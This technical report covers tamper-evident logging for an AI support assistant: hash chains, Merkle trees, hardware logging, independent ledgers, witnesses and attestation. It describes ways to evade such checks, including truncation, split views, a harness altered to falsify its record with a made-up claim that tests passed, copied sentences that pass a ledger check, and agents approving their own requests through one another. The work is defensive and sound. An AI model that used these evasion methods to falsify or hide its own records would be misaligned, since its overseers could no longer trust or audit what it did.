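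The trusted machine is another weak point, because anyone who has A₀ can forge the whole log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an auditor can verify entries without holding a secret that would also let the auditor forge them.

Whether a change shows also depends on how many tags the auditor checks. Since each chain digest depends on all earlier entries, Schneier and Kelsey treated a valid tag on the newest digest as proof of the whole log. Ma and Tsudik showed that an intruder can defeat this check. The intruder changes r-81c4, recomputes the chain digests and waits for the next request. The server then uses the current key to produce a valid tag for the altered chain. An auditor who has the trusted machine check only this newest tag will accept the log. The tags on r-81c4 and r-81c5 are now wrong, but the trusted machine detects this only when it receives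 the full log and checks each tag.

### Truncation

Truncation means removing the latest entries. If an intruder deletes r-81c4 and r-81c5, the two remaining entries still have correct chain digests and tags, and the log looks as though no request arrived after them. Intruders have good reason to truncate a log, because the last entries before they took control are the most likely to show how they got in.

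Schneier and Kelsey's remedy is a closing record, a special last entry that the server writes when it finishes a log file. The server then destroys the key. An intruder who arrives later can't shorten the file and add a new closing record, because that would require an old key. A file still in use has no closing record yet, so the company would have to close its files often, perhaps every hour, to limit what an intruder could cut off.

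Ma and Tsudik's remedy also works for open files. The server combines all the tags into one and erases the individual tags. Suppose the four tags are 24, 58, 12 and 77, and the server keeps only the last two digits of their sum, 71. An intruder who wants to remove the last two entries needs the sum of the first two tags, which is 82. Working that out from 71 would require subtracting 12 and 77, but those tags and the keys that produced them are gone. A guess would succeed one time in 100. With 64-bit tags, it would succeed about one time in 18 quintillion.

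With a single total, a failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system named Nitro, which saves the running total from time to time. Saving the 82 in readable form would give the intruder the number needed for the truncation, so Nitro disguises it. In the small example, the server could add a one-time mask of 40, store 22 (the last two digits of 122) and then erase the mask. An auditor with the starting secret can work out the mask, recover the 82 and confirm that the first two entries are intact, even if later ones are not.

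Nitro derives everything from a secret state S with a keyed one-way function F:

- next state: S′ = F(S, 0)
- next key: K′ = F(S, 1)
- mask: X = F(S, 2)
- new total: T′ = T ⊕ MAC(K, entry)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, a bit-by-bit operation used here in place of addition. Zhao and colleagues proved that an intruder can pass the check with altered entries only by breaking one of the functions F and MAC or by making a very lucky guess.

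Crashes are harder to deal with. The running total is in memory, so an ordinary crash can destroy it and make the next check fail even though nobody has tampered with anything. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) lists these false alarms among the main weaknesses of tamper-evident logs. An intruder could also crash the server on purpose and leave much the same evidence.

A checkpoint stored on another system survives the crash. If it lists four entries and the log has two, someone or something has removed the other two. A checkpoint can't reveal the removal of entries written after it. If the support assistant's server sends a checkpoint every minute, up to 3,000 requests are not yet covered by one at any time.

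### Merkle trees

To prove with a hash chain that r-81c4 is in the log, the company has to supply a digest for every entry between r-81c4 and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that this would take an average of 40 million digests, or 800 MB, for a log of 80 million events. They replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs. For a log of eight entries the tree looks like this:

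```
                      root
               /               \
          H(1-4)                H(5-8)
         /      \              /      \
     H(1-2)   H(3-4)       H(5-6)   H(7-8)
     /   \    /   \        /   \    /   \
    h1   h2  h3   h4      h5   h6  h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the digest of entry 3, H(3-4) is the digest of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root. A change to any entry changes the root, so the company can make a checkpoint by signing only the root and the number of entries.

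An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If r-81c4 is entry 3, the company gives the auditor the entry and three digests: h4, H(1-2) and H(5-8). The auditor then works upwards:

1. The entry gives h3.
2. h3 and h4 give H(3-4).
3. H(1-2) and H(3-4) give H(1-4).
4. H(1-4) and H(5-8) give the root, which must match the checkpoint.

The auditor never sees the other seven entries. The company can't cheat by making up a value for h4, because the result would not match the root.

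A consistency proof shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor has checkpoints from when the log had six entries and when it had eight. The company supplies H(1-4), H(5-6) and H(7-8). The auditor combines H(5-6) with a marker for the two empty places, then combines the result with H(1-4), which should give the old root. Repeating the calculation with H(7-8) in place of the marker should give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because the same two digests cover them each time. An operator who had changed entry 3 between the checkpoints could not make both calculations work.

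For n entries, an inclusion proof takes log₂ n digests, rounded up. With SHA-256, each is 32 bytes long.

| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof with a tree | Average proof with a chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3 digests, 96 bytes | About 128 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 digests, 640 bytes | About 17 MB |
| 4,320,000 (one day of the support assistant) | 23 digests, 736 bytes | About 69 MB |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 digests, 960 bytes | About 17 GB |

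Crosby and Wallach's proofs were somewhat larger, at about 3 KB for 80 million events. In their design, a proof may also have to rebuild the path to the newest entry, which can double the number of digests. Their program added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine made the signatures, while the support assistant needs only 50 a second.

The tree also lets an investigator check that search results are complete. Suppose an investigator asks for all entries in which version 6 answered. The company could leave one out, and inclusion proofs for the others wouldn't reveal it. Crosby and Wallach therefore give each node a flag that is on if any entry below it has the property being searched for, and include the flags in the digests. The company can then skip a whole branch by showing that its flag is off. If it skips a branch with a matching entry, the investigator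 can see that the flag is on. The company has to choose the searchable properties when it creates the log.

These logs reveal tampering only if someone audits them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will audit a checkpoint can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors don't have to examine every checkpoint, as long as the operator can't predict which ones they will choose. If each checkpoint has a 10% chance of being audited, an operator who cheats in 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of escaping detection. Auditors also have to compare checkpoints with each other, since a dishonest operator could show each auditor a different tree.

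### Write-once storage

To keep the entries themselves, a company needs storage that an intruder can't erase. Schneier and Kelsey mention writable CDs, write-once discs and paper. The astronomer Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

A Merkle tree suits such storage well. Once a branch is full, its digest never changes, so the software can write entries and finished digests one after another without changing anything it has already written.

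But commercial write-once drives are hard to manage remotely. Ahmad and colleagues point out that somebody has to replace a full drive by hand. An administrator reading the log remotely must also get it through the server's operating system, and an intruder who controls that system can send back something else. Write-once storage also makes it harder to erase personal data when the law requires it.

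### The delay before an entry is safe

Servers usually collect log entries in memory and write them to storage in batches. Until an entry is written, no storage can protect it, and an intruder with full control of the server can edit or delete it. Researchers call this delay the tamper window.

Most measurements of tamper-evident logging concern the operating system's audit log, which records events such as opening a file, starting a program or changing an account's permissions. On the example company's server, this log could show who replaced the files in the folder for version 7. The audit log grows much faster than the invocation log, because a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second.

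Sending log entries in batches is much faster than sending them one at a time. Ahmad and colleagues measured 90 microseconds to send one small entry to a drive over USB and 4.4 milliseconds to send 2,000 together. Sending those 2,000 separately would take about 181 milliseconds. Some systems therefore wait ten seconds or more between batches, but an intruder may need only a few hundred milliseconds to remove the traces of an attack.

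HardLog stores the log on a separate small computer that accepts new entries but lets nobody on the server change old ones. The server must wait until all earlier entries are on this device before it starts a program or changes permissions, which attackers usually have to do to gain control. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Administrators can fetch the log from the device over an authenticated connection, without relying on the server's operating system to deliver it unaltered.

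Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long. Mishra and Sekar tested published attacks on three recent Linux flaws, and each gained full control of the machine within that time. HardLog would still have the complete record if the attack had to start a program first, but might not if it exploited a flaw in a routine operation such as reading a file.

Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, needs no special hardware. It sends entries over the network to a locked-down server, and its tamper window is typically between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds. A short network failure makes the window much longer, because entries pile up on the machine under attack. WinSeal can therefore tag each entry so that an intruder who deletes the waiting entries leaves evidence.

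The WinSeal paper also reports that the window of eAudit, the logger on which WinSeal is based, was close to 100 milliseconds on a busy machine but could reach several seconds on a quiet one, because entries sat in a partly filled buffer. An operator who measures the window only during peak hours could miss this.

These delays are easier to manage for the invocation log. At 50 requests a second, a 15-millisecond window contains less than one entry on average, while a ten-second batch contains 500. The company can send each entry to another system as soon as the assistant has answered.

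### Measured costs

Early tamper-evident loggers could be too slow to keep a complete log. When Zhao and colleagues tested QuickLog2, a system from 2022, it added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored. It also lost most of its entries under heavy load. In a simulation of a busy mail server, QuickLog2 lost 94% of the log data, while Nitro lost 0.4%. Across all seven stress tests, the highest loss was 98% for QuickLog2 and 2.2% for Nitro.

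The cryptography caused only part of the slowdown. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's tags to eAudit without redesigning it, the overhead rose to nearly six times its previous level. Nitro avoids most of this increase by giving each processor core its own key and running total, so the cores don't wait for each other. It also moves entries out of memory less often. That is reasonable if the aim is only to detect tampering, because an intruder with full control can reach both the memory and the disk. A company that sends entries to a protected device or another server needs to move them out more often, because an intruder can destroy any entry still in memory.

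| System | Type of protection | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HardLog | Separate device | Programs ran 6.3% slower on average |
| WinSeal | Fast copies to another server | 9.5% overhead, or 15% with tags |
| Nitro | Tags for every entry | 10 to 25 times better performance than earlier systems in stress tests, 2 to 10 times in everyday use |

The researchers used different machines and programs, so the figures don't show which system is fastest.

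Lost entries can also look like tampering. According to Mishra and Sekar, a single dropped entry in earlier systems made all later ones impossible to check, because each key depended on the number of entries before it. WinSeal gives every entry a sequence number and derives the entry's key from that number. If entry 3 is missing, the auditor can still check entry 4. The auditor can also see from the gap in the numbers that one entry is missing, but needs other evidence to determine whether an overload or an intruder removed it.

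### Sealed records of AI agents

Developers of AI agents have begun to use the same methods, but tracing tools record an agent's steps in ordinary databases. In June 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven such tools, including MLflow's, and found none that makes its stored traces tamper-evident.

His own system, NovaFabric, packs the record of an agent's run, including its model calls, tool calls and software environment, into a set of files. It then signs the record, gets a timestamp from an outside service and enters the record in a Merkle tree log. When he altered sealed records in three ways, the check rejected them each time.

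The tests also showed that a sealed record can be incomplete. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or through its standard tool interface, but on average it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios called for. It is also designed to drop events when its buffer is full rather than slow down the agent. As with any signature, whoever holds the key can seal a false record. The guarantees also assume that the recording software records events accurately, so an agent that can alter the record before NovaFabric signs it can defeat the system.

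Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put a hash chain and Merkle trees together. Their program links each action to the one before it and builds a tree for every batch. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, it computes:

Rₜ = hash(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Each R therefore also covers all earlier batches, and removing a whole batch breaks the sequence. The program publishes these values on a public blockchain, where the operator can't replace them. In tests on simulated agent activity, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms.

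The typical delay was 48 microseconds per event, and each event took up 512 extra bytes, which would be about 2.2 GB a day for the support assistant. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events with batches of 100, or about $99 a day at the assistant's traffic. Batches of 10,000 would reduce this to about $1 a day, but the company would publish a value every 200 seconds instead of every two, giving an intruder longer to alter entries before a published value covered them.

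### What the check guarantees

Suppose the company's server sends a checkpoint to a separate system at the start of every minute. Request r-81c4 arrives at 14:05:22 on 3 March, and an intruder takes full control of the server at 14:06:20.

| Entries written | What the intruder can do without detection |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 14:06:00, including r-81c4 | Nothing, because any change, deletion or insertion conflicts with the checkpoint |
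| From 14:06:00 to 14:06:20, about 1,000 entries | With a plain chain or tree, change or delete any of them. With keys that change after each entry, the intruder can't rewrite them, but may be able to delete them and make the loss look like a crash |
| After 14:06:20 | Write anything, with valid digests and tags |

The intruder can still destroy the entries in the first row if no protected copy exists. The company would know they were missing but not what they contained. An entry that was false when the server wrote it will also pass the check, and the company would need a second, independent record to expose it.

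The guarantee also holds only if the hash function remains secure, the intruder cannot reach the checkpoint, and somebody compares the checkpoint with the log. Under those conditions, any change to an entry will be noticed if the server wrote the entry before the break-in and a trusted checkpoint covers it.

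## Logs checked against a second, independent record

A hash chain or a Merkle tree can't show that an entry was true when the server wrote it, or that the server recorded every event. To find false or missing entries, an auditor needs a separate record of the same events, kept by a party outside the logged system.

### What agent software records about itself

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second, independently written record helps in auditing AI agents. An agent's model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its prompts, runs the tools it calls and records what happened. An auditor who arrives later usually has only the harness's record.

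Researchers used a language model to audit sixteen open-source frameworks for running agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. The model had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another company, gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no checkable record. The audit required public source code, so it doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code.

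Dai and colleagues then gave one harness, the coding tool aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the digests from the false record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains more generally that signatures, chains and checkpoints can't establish that a log is complete, because leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor a checkpoint of them.

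Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model to send only one. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, mostly for this reason or because SWE-agent rejected an argument. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had a second record of the same runs.

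### How often readers notice a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false entry because it doesn't fit the rest of the record. They changed one entry in each of 115 records and gave the clean and altered copies to three language models in separate sessions. Twenty volunteers also judged the copies, and each copy received three verdicts. The researchers had repaired the program that made the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance.

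The last column below applies the measured rates to a collection in which one record in 100 is false.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of alerts that would be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | About 1 in 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | About 1 in 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | About 1 in 50 |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% | About 1 in 27 |

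Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 with the invented claim, which described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record.

The models also overstated how well their evidence was supported. They had to quote the passages they based their answers on and mark whether each quotation was supported by anything besides the agent's own words. Depending on the model, they marked 87% to 96% of their quotations as supported in this way, while a mechanical check found such support for 41% to 69%. A company that uses a language model to review its logs shouldn't treat the model's confidence as corroboration.

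### The outside ledger

Any harness has to call the model and act on the machine it runs on, so Dai and colleagues kept a second record of activity at both points. A proxy, a program through which all traffic to the model passes, logged every request and reply. Another program logged each process that started and each file that changed. The harness couldn't write to this second record.

Software then checked the harness's record against the ledger for omitted messages, which appear only in the ledger, and for fabricated or rewritten messages, which appear only in the record. Some differences are legitimate. For example, the harness may save the output of an agent's last tool call without sending it back to the model. The software therefore needs a short list of exemptions for each record format.

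Researchers who write exemptions after seeing the data can make almost any false alarm disappear. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues therefore fixed their rules before collecting 84 new runs from three harnesses, with GPT-5.5 as the model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations:

| Type of alteration | Found |
| --- | --- |
| Fabrication | 19 of 19 |
| Rewrite | 16 of 17 |
| Omission | 29 of 30 |

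The check for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15, all from SWE-agent, because they were missing tool calls. The rules weren't simply too lenient, since the software flagged every clean record when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different task.

An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions named beforehand. The number of false alarms fell to one only after the researchers read the records and added more exemptions. A company that introduces a ledger for a new kind of log should expect a similar period of adjustment.

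The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass the check. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied genuine sentences passed, because the check tested only whether a sentence was in the ledger. A stricter rule lets each ledger entry match the record only once, except for repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

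These results come from five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they don't establish how well the method works on a busy customer service. The method also requires trusting whoever runs the ledger, since the owner of the database can rewrite it. To check for rewriting, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the November test, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

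### Split views and Certificate Transparency

An operator can also deceive people by keeping two logs. It could show an auditor a log that includes r-81c4 and show the customer who complained a log without it, each with a valid checkpoint signed by the company. This is called a split view, and neither the auditor nor the customer can detect it alone.

The best-developed defences come from the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the bank's site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a false certificate lets an impostor pose as the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities have to enter their certificates in public append-only logs, where monitors look for any that a site's owner never requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites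 the case of Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates were discovered through these logs.

A dishonest log operator could defeat the monitors. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes an operator who keeps two copies of the log, A and B, and puts a false certificate only in A. The operator shows A to browsers, which accept the certificate as open to public scrutiny, and B to monitors, which find nothing wrong.

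If a browser and a monitor compared checkpoints, they would find two different signed digests for logs of the same length, which would prove cheating, but they may never be in contact. A witness, which is an outside organisation, does the comparison for them. It keeps the latest checkpoint it has seen from each log and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, by signing, the witness states that this is the largest consistent version of the log it had seen at a given time. Readers then reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

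Witnesses don't read a log's entries, so they will sign its checkpoints even if it is full of false entries. This also makes them cheap to run. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* notes that a witness needs to store only one checkpoint per log, and that organisations can offer the service for free. In his system, collecting the signatures takes less than a second. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians run 15 small devices built for witnessing.

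Witnesses can stop an operator from showing different logs to different readers only if enough of them must sign. If there are *m* witnesses and every reader requires signatures from *q* of them, any two groups of signers share at least 2*q* − *m* members. Valsorda's service requires two of three, so any two groups share at least one witness, and the operator can show two logs only if that witness signs both. With three of ten, 2*q* − *m* is negative, so two groups need not overlap. The operator could then show one log to three witnesses and another to the remaining seven, even if all ten behaved honestly. Valsorda proposes giving monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any three witnesses a reader relies on must then include at least one of those eight.

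Witnesses can't detect an entry that is missing from every copy. When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours, but a dishonest operator might never add it. Some Chrome users let their browser send these promises to Google, which checks that the certificates were added. Treitz's formal analysis found that this auditing removes the need to assume log operators are honest, whereas exchanging checkpoints doesn't.

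The example company could use the same idea by returning a signed receipt with every answer. If a customer had a receipt for r-81c4 but the log had no matching entry, the customer would have proof that the company had broken its promise.

### Where to keep the second record

A second record helps most when the person who can change the log has no control over that record. Each place it could be kept protects it from different people.

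| Location | What it adds | Who could falsify both records | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate account in the same company | A full copy, available at once | Anyone with administrator rights over both accounts, or leaders who direct both teams | No protection against the company itself |
| The customer | Receipts or transcripts of the customer's own requests | The company together with that customer | Covers nobody else's requests; customers may lose their copies |
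| The model provider | Its own copy of calls, and a bill | The company together with the provider | Exists only for rented models; copies may be incomplete |
| A public log with witnesses | One history for all readers | The company together with enough witnesses | Usually holds only digests |
| A public blockchain | A dated digest that strangers can check | The company together with whoever could rewrite the chain | Holds only digests; somebody has to watch for delays |

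A natural starting point is to keep logs in a separate account that the agent can't access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a cybersecurity centre at NIST has called for logs that AI agents can't tamper with. A separate account meets that need, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects the company of tampering.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the customer and the service both sign a digest of all the customer's conversations, so neither can later substitute another version and claim the other agreed to it. The customer's devices also exchange these digests. If the service shows a phone one history and a laptop another, the two signed digests are evidence of it. The added data increased the size of a conversation with 21 KB of text by 0.9%. The design allows for edited prompts, regenerated answers and deleted conversations, which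 a simple chain of entries would represent poorly.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five arrangements for their Agent Flight Recorder and found that only a blockchain suits parties who distrust each other and never agreed on a neutral record keeper. They also tested ten split logs, in which different parties are shown different versions. Neither a hash chain nor Merkle trees exposed any of them, because each version was internally consistent, but comparison with the published digests exposed all ten. For a company's internal audits, the team considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

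At the researchers' assumed prices, publishing a digest every ten minutes would cost about $990 a day on Ethereum, but only about 33 cents a day on a network built on top of it.

With ten minutes between checkpoints, up to 30,000 of the support assistant's latest entries are exposed to tampering at any time. The company can reduce this risk by sending each entry to the separate account as soon as the server writes it. The published checkpoint would then mainly guard against someone who controls both accounts.

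### Reconciling the support assistant's log

Reconciliation means comparing the log with other records of the same activity and explaining the differences. For the support assistant, the closest such record would be a list kept by the gateway, the machine that passes customers' requests to the model. If the gateway records the ID, time and size of every request, a program can compare all 4.32 million IDs with the log each day and list any that are missing.

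If the gateway also numbers the requests, gaps in the log are visible even without the full list. The logging server shouldn't assign the numbers itself, because an intruder on that server could renumber the remaining entries to hide the gaps. Numbering can't reveal that the newest entries are gone, so the gateway should also report its latest number every minute.

Network equipment can provide a count that doesn't depend on either program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that computes digests of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. An inspector could later pick any digest and demand the matching data to examine on a secure system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that keep random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips, for comparison with what the operator declared. Both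 proposals are designed for states or companies that distrust each other. The example company could start with ordinary connection counts from its network switches, although a single connection may carry several requests.

GPU time gives a rougher check. If the company can predict the GPU load from the logged tokens to within 2%, up to 86,400 requests of average size could be missing each day without a noticeable discrepancy.

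If the company rented the model instead of running it on its own servers, it could also calculate the expected charge from the log and compare it with the bill. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) gives this formula for one request:

cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

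Providers charge less for cached tokens, which are parts of the prompt they have recently processed. Request r-81c4 had 412 input and 186 output tokens. If 300 of the input tokens were cached, and the prices per million tokens were $3 for uncached input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, the request would cost $0.0032. An auditor who forgot the discount would expect $0.0040. If all requests were like this one, someone could delete a fifth of the log and that auditor's estimate for the remaining entries would still match the bill.

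Totals can match even when individual charges are wrong. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a bill may count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. In their system, the provider signs evidence for each call, so a customer can check the charges against individual calls. The system adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

The provider may also report false quantities. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, points out that a correct deduction from a customer's balance confirms the arithmetic but not the token count. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three methods for auditing token counts relied on the provider's own reports. In the most permissive case, a provider could inflate the count of hidden reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection.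 A bill is therefore better evidence against an intruder in the customer's account, who can't edit it, than against the provider.

Even without tampering, two records rarely agree exactly. If the gateway's clock is two seconds ahead of the log server's, about 100 requests around midnight will fall on different days in the two records. Software can also lose entries when several programs write to one file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured silent losses of 9.66% with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight. Before treating a discrepancy as tampering, the company should measure how much its records differ on an ordinary day.

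### Planted requests and random samples

A company without a complete second list can create a small one. It sends ordinary-looking test requests through the assistant, keeps their IDs elsewhere and later checks that the log contains them. If a fraction *f* of all entries is missing at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test requests is among them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, the chance is about 95%. Three thousand test requests a day is one every 29 seconds, or 0.07% of the assistant's traffic. Deleting a whole hour of the log would remove about 125 of them.

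Planted requests are a poor defence against an intruder who deletes only their own entries, because none of the planted requests would be missing. The same formula works better with requests drawn at random from the gateway's list, which includes the intruder's requests, so any deletion can turn up in the sample. Comparing all the IDs is better still where practical, but sampling is useful for slower checks, such as comparing the full text of each answer with the customer's copy.

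| Entries deleted in a day | Chance that a sample of 3,000 reveals it | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43,200 | Nearly 100% | About 300 |
| 4,320 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 432 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 100 | 7% | About 130,000 |

The auditor should choose the sample after the log's checkpoint is public. Otherwise, someone who learned which requests were in the sample could restore just those entries.

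### Cost, shared administrators and shared inputs

Keeping a second record adds work and can more than double the storage needed. In Dai and colleagues' November test, the ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much space in the format they used. Their proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The support assistant could use less storage by keeping only a 32-byte digest of each prompt and another of each answer. These would come to about 276 MB a day and avoid a second store of customers' text. Digests can reveal that an answer was rewritten, but they can't restore a deleted answer. Staff time may be the larger expense, since somebody has to investigate the mismatches.

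A more serious objection is that two records under the same administrators may not be independent. Jing refers to two controls in NIST's security catalogue that address this: separation of duties, and protection of audit information from unauthorised changes. At the example company, the engineers who run the assistant could be allowed to add entries to the second account but not to change them. The security staff who manage that account would not be allowed to deploy models.

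Like approval by two people, this separation fails if one administrator controls both groups' accounts. AI agents add another difficulty because, according to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, they can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Separating the groups also doesn't restrain a leader who can give orders to both, so a company that wants outsiders to believe its log needs an outside record keeper.

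Comparing two records will also miss a false entry if the same compromised program, such as the serving software, sent it to both. Dai and colleagues tested a version of this problem by altering a harness so that the output of a failed test read as a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The half of their ledger that recorded model traffic therefore contained the false result. The other half, which recorded processes on the machine, still had the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which there was a failed result to falsify, and there were no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

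The company should collect its second record at a different point from the first. A gateway on a separate machine can record the customer's request before it reaches the serving software and the answer after it leaves, so it can expose a log entry that misstates either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that one authentic request missing from the log is enough to prove the log incomplete, but agreement between the two records supports a claim of completeness only if the second record would have caught every request.

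A request that an intruder types on the model server itself never passes through the gateway, so it could be missing from both records. A handful of such requests would make no visible difference to the GPU measurements. Dai and colleagues prevented this kind of bypass by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was their proxy. The gateway also can't detect which weights produced an answer, so a false "version 7" label would pass through it unnoticed. To rule out either problem, the company needs evidence about the software running on the server.

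## Hardware attestation and proofs of what was run

A server's report of a digest of its own weights proves little, because anyone who controls the server can falsify the report. Two techniques make this hard, even for the operator. In remote attestation, a chip in the server signs a statement about which software the server has loaded. In a cryptographic proof of inference, the server computes a proof that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Attestation is in commercial use, but complete proofs are still too slow for large models.

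### Measured boot

In a measured boot, each program computes a digest of the next one before starting it and adds that digest to a register in the hardware. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart resets it. The register works like a hash chain, so the small formula from earlier can illustrate it. The formula multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new digest and takes the remainder after division by 97.

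| Component | Digest | Register | Register if someone altered the serving software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Operating system | 58 | 77 | 77 |
| Serving software | 12 (13 if altered) | 6 | 7 |
| Model weights | 50 | 13 | 23 |

The altered serving software can report anything once it runs, but by then the operating system has already recorded the software's digest. With numbers this small, the software could still bring the register back to 13 by reporting 40 instead of 50 for the weights. SHA-256 makes finding such a number practically impossible.

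The register reflects only what the engineers choose to measure. If the serving software measures the weights but not the system prompt, editing the prompt doesn't change the register's value. Model signing has the same limitation.

Start-up digests would also be of little use if an administrator could change the program in memory afterwards. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the software in a protected area, often a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks access by the rest of the server's software, including the host's operating system. Intel's version for virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

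### The signed statement and the verifier's check

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, describes what the hardware signs: digests of the running software, the processor's model, its firmware version and a unique identifier. A check goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server a new random number.
2. The processor signs a statement containing that number and the digests. The signing key is specific to the processor and protected by its hardware.
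3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the processor's key to the manufacturer's public key.
4. The verifier compares the digests with a list of approved ones and rejects outdated firmware.

Without the random number, which Apple calls a freshness code, an operator could save a genuine statement on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's statement.

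The check is more useful if a server must pass it to get the keys it needs. ANSSI recommends releasing the keys to sensitive data only after a successful attestation. DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, has demonstrated this with an AI model. After its service checked the server's statement, it issued a 90-day certificate tied to the attested digests and released the key that decrypted the model. A server with altered software would have failed the check and would not have received the key. The service also entered the statement in Rekor, a public log.

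### A log-signing key tied to the software

According to ACM Queue, software in the protected area can have the hardware sign a message it supplies, such as a public key, together with the software's digests. The example company could use this to protect its invocation log. When version 7 starts, the serving software creates a new key pair in protected memory. The processor signs a statement containing the public key and the digests, and the software then signs every log entry with the private key.

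An investigator who doubts the entry for r-81c4 first checks its signature with the public key, then looks up the statement for that key. If the digests in the statement match the approved ones, the entry came from the approved software, running with the approved weights. An administrator who later changes "version 7" to "version 6" can't produce a new signature, because the private key never left protected memory. Sharif's signed answers don't rule out that the server just filled in the digest of a better model, but the same arrangement would.

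Signatures don't prevent someone from deleting log entries. Numbering the entries helps, but the software loses count if someone restarts the server, so the company should still send checkpoints elsewhere. The company also has to keep every attestation statement for as long as it keeps the log, because without the statement, an entry's signature is still valid but no one can tell which program signed it.

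### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run AI features that are too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a user's device decides which servers to trust:

1. Apple publishes digests of all the code in each release in an append-only public log.
2. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed. The server's security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list of permitted code, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
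3. The device receives a list of available servers, checks their certificates and compares their attested digests with the releases in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

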